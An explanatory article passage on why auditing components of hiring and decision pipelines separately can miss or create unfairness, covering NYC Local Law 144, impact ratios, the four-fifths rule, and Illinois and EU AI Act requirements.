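Correcting all three components separately removed most of the overall gap, although theory doesn't guarantee this. The method did less well at identifying which component to correct first. With adjusted scores, the first satisfaction score seemed the most important and the second the least, but retraining reversed that order. The two columns come from slightly different data, and retraining removes a component's gap less completely, which may explain the reversal. Still, a regulator should check such a ranking before relying on it.

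The effect of correcting each component separately also depends on how the components' scores are correlated. In artificial data where two components were independent, correcting both reduced the gap in exposure between groups from 0.53 to almost zero. When the two scores were negatively correlated for one group, the same corrections left a gap of 0.25.

### Parts that look unfair

Correcting a single component can make the whole system less fair because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two components may be biased in opposite directions. In the loan case, suppose the insurer approved v with a chance of 0.95 and u with a chance of 0.75. Its gap of 0.20 would be four times its limit, but the overall chances would be 0.464 for v and 0.493 for u, a gap of only 0.029. If an auditor made the insurer approve both with a chance of 0.95, the overall gap would rise to 0.161.

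u still has a complaint against the insurer, as in the case of the two colleges whose prejudices cancelled out. But sometimes an imbalance is deliberate, as when an aid office favours poorer students or advertisers use wider gaps because a random draw will later shrink them. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't safely establish whether a system is fair or unfair. Dwork and colleagues find that simple audits of the separate stages of a pipeline can miss systematic unfairness.

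### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require a test of hiring software. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from NYC DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* summarises, require selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

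The law tests each tool separately and compares groups. Suppose an employer uses two tools in succession, and each passes 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tools decide independently and everyone in a group has the same chance of passing, 25 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second pass both tools. The combined ratio is 0.64, which fails the rule.

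Pooling data from several employers in an audit is different from testing the combined result of their decisions. The city's guidance allows a software supplier to give an auditor data from many employers, and its worked example seems to merge them all. Bommasani and colleagues show that merging can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the hiring software recommended 52.5 per cent of black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But about a quarter of applications from black applicants went to positions where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers compare this pattern to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could leave the totals equal. They want auditors to test each position separately. That would reveal more discrimination by individual employers, but it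 wouldn't show which applicants are turned down everywhere they apply.

Enforcement of the law has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Employers also have some discretion over whether the law covers them.

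Illinois has taken a different approach, though its law also concerns what each employer does. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, ban the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI in them (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems for recruitment as high-risk by default. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the requirements for such systems start on 2 August 2026 and apply to the companies that provide a system and those that use it. When an applicant's result depends on systems from several suppliers at several employers, no single company is responsible for the combination. The Act does not require anyone to test a person's chance of getting at least one job.

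Government agencies would struggle to run such a test with the data they now collect. Large American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government each year, but the figures are anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one employer to the next. A supplier that screens applicants for many employers already has records linking each applicant's results across those employers, at least for the decisions its own software makes. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain these records, and that legislators consider giving researchers access too.
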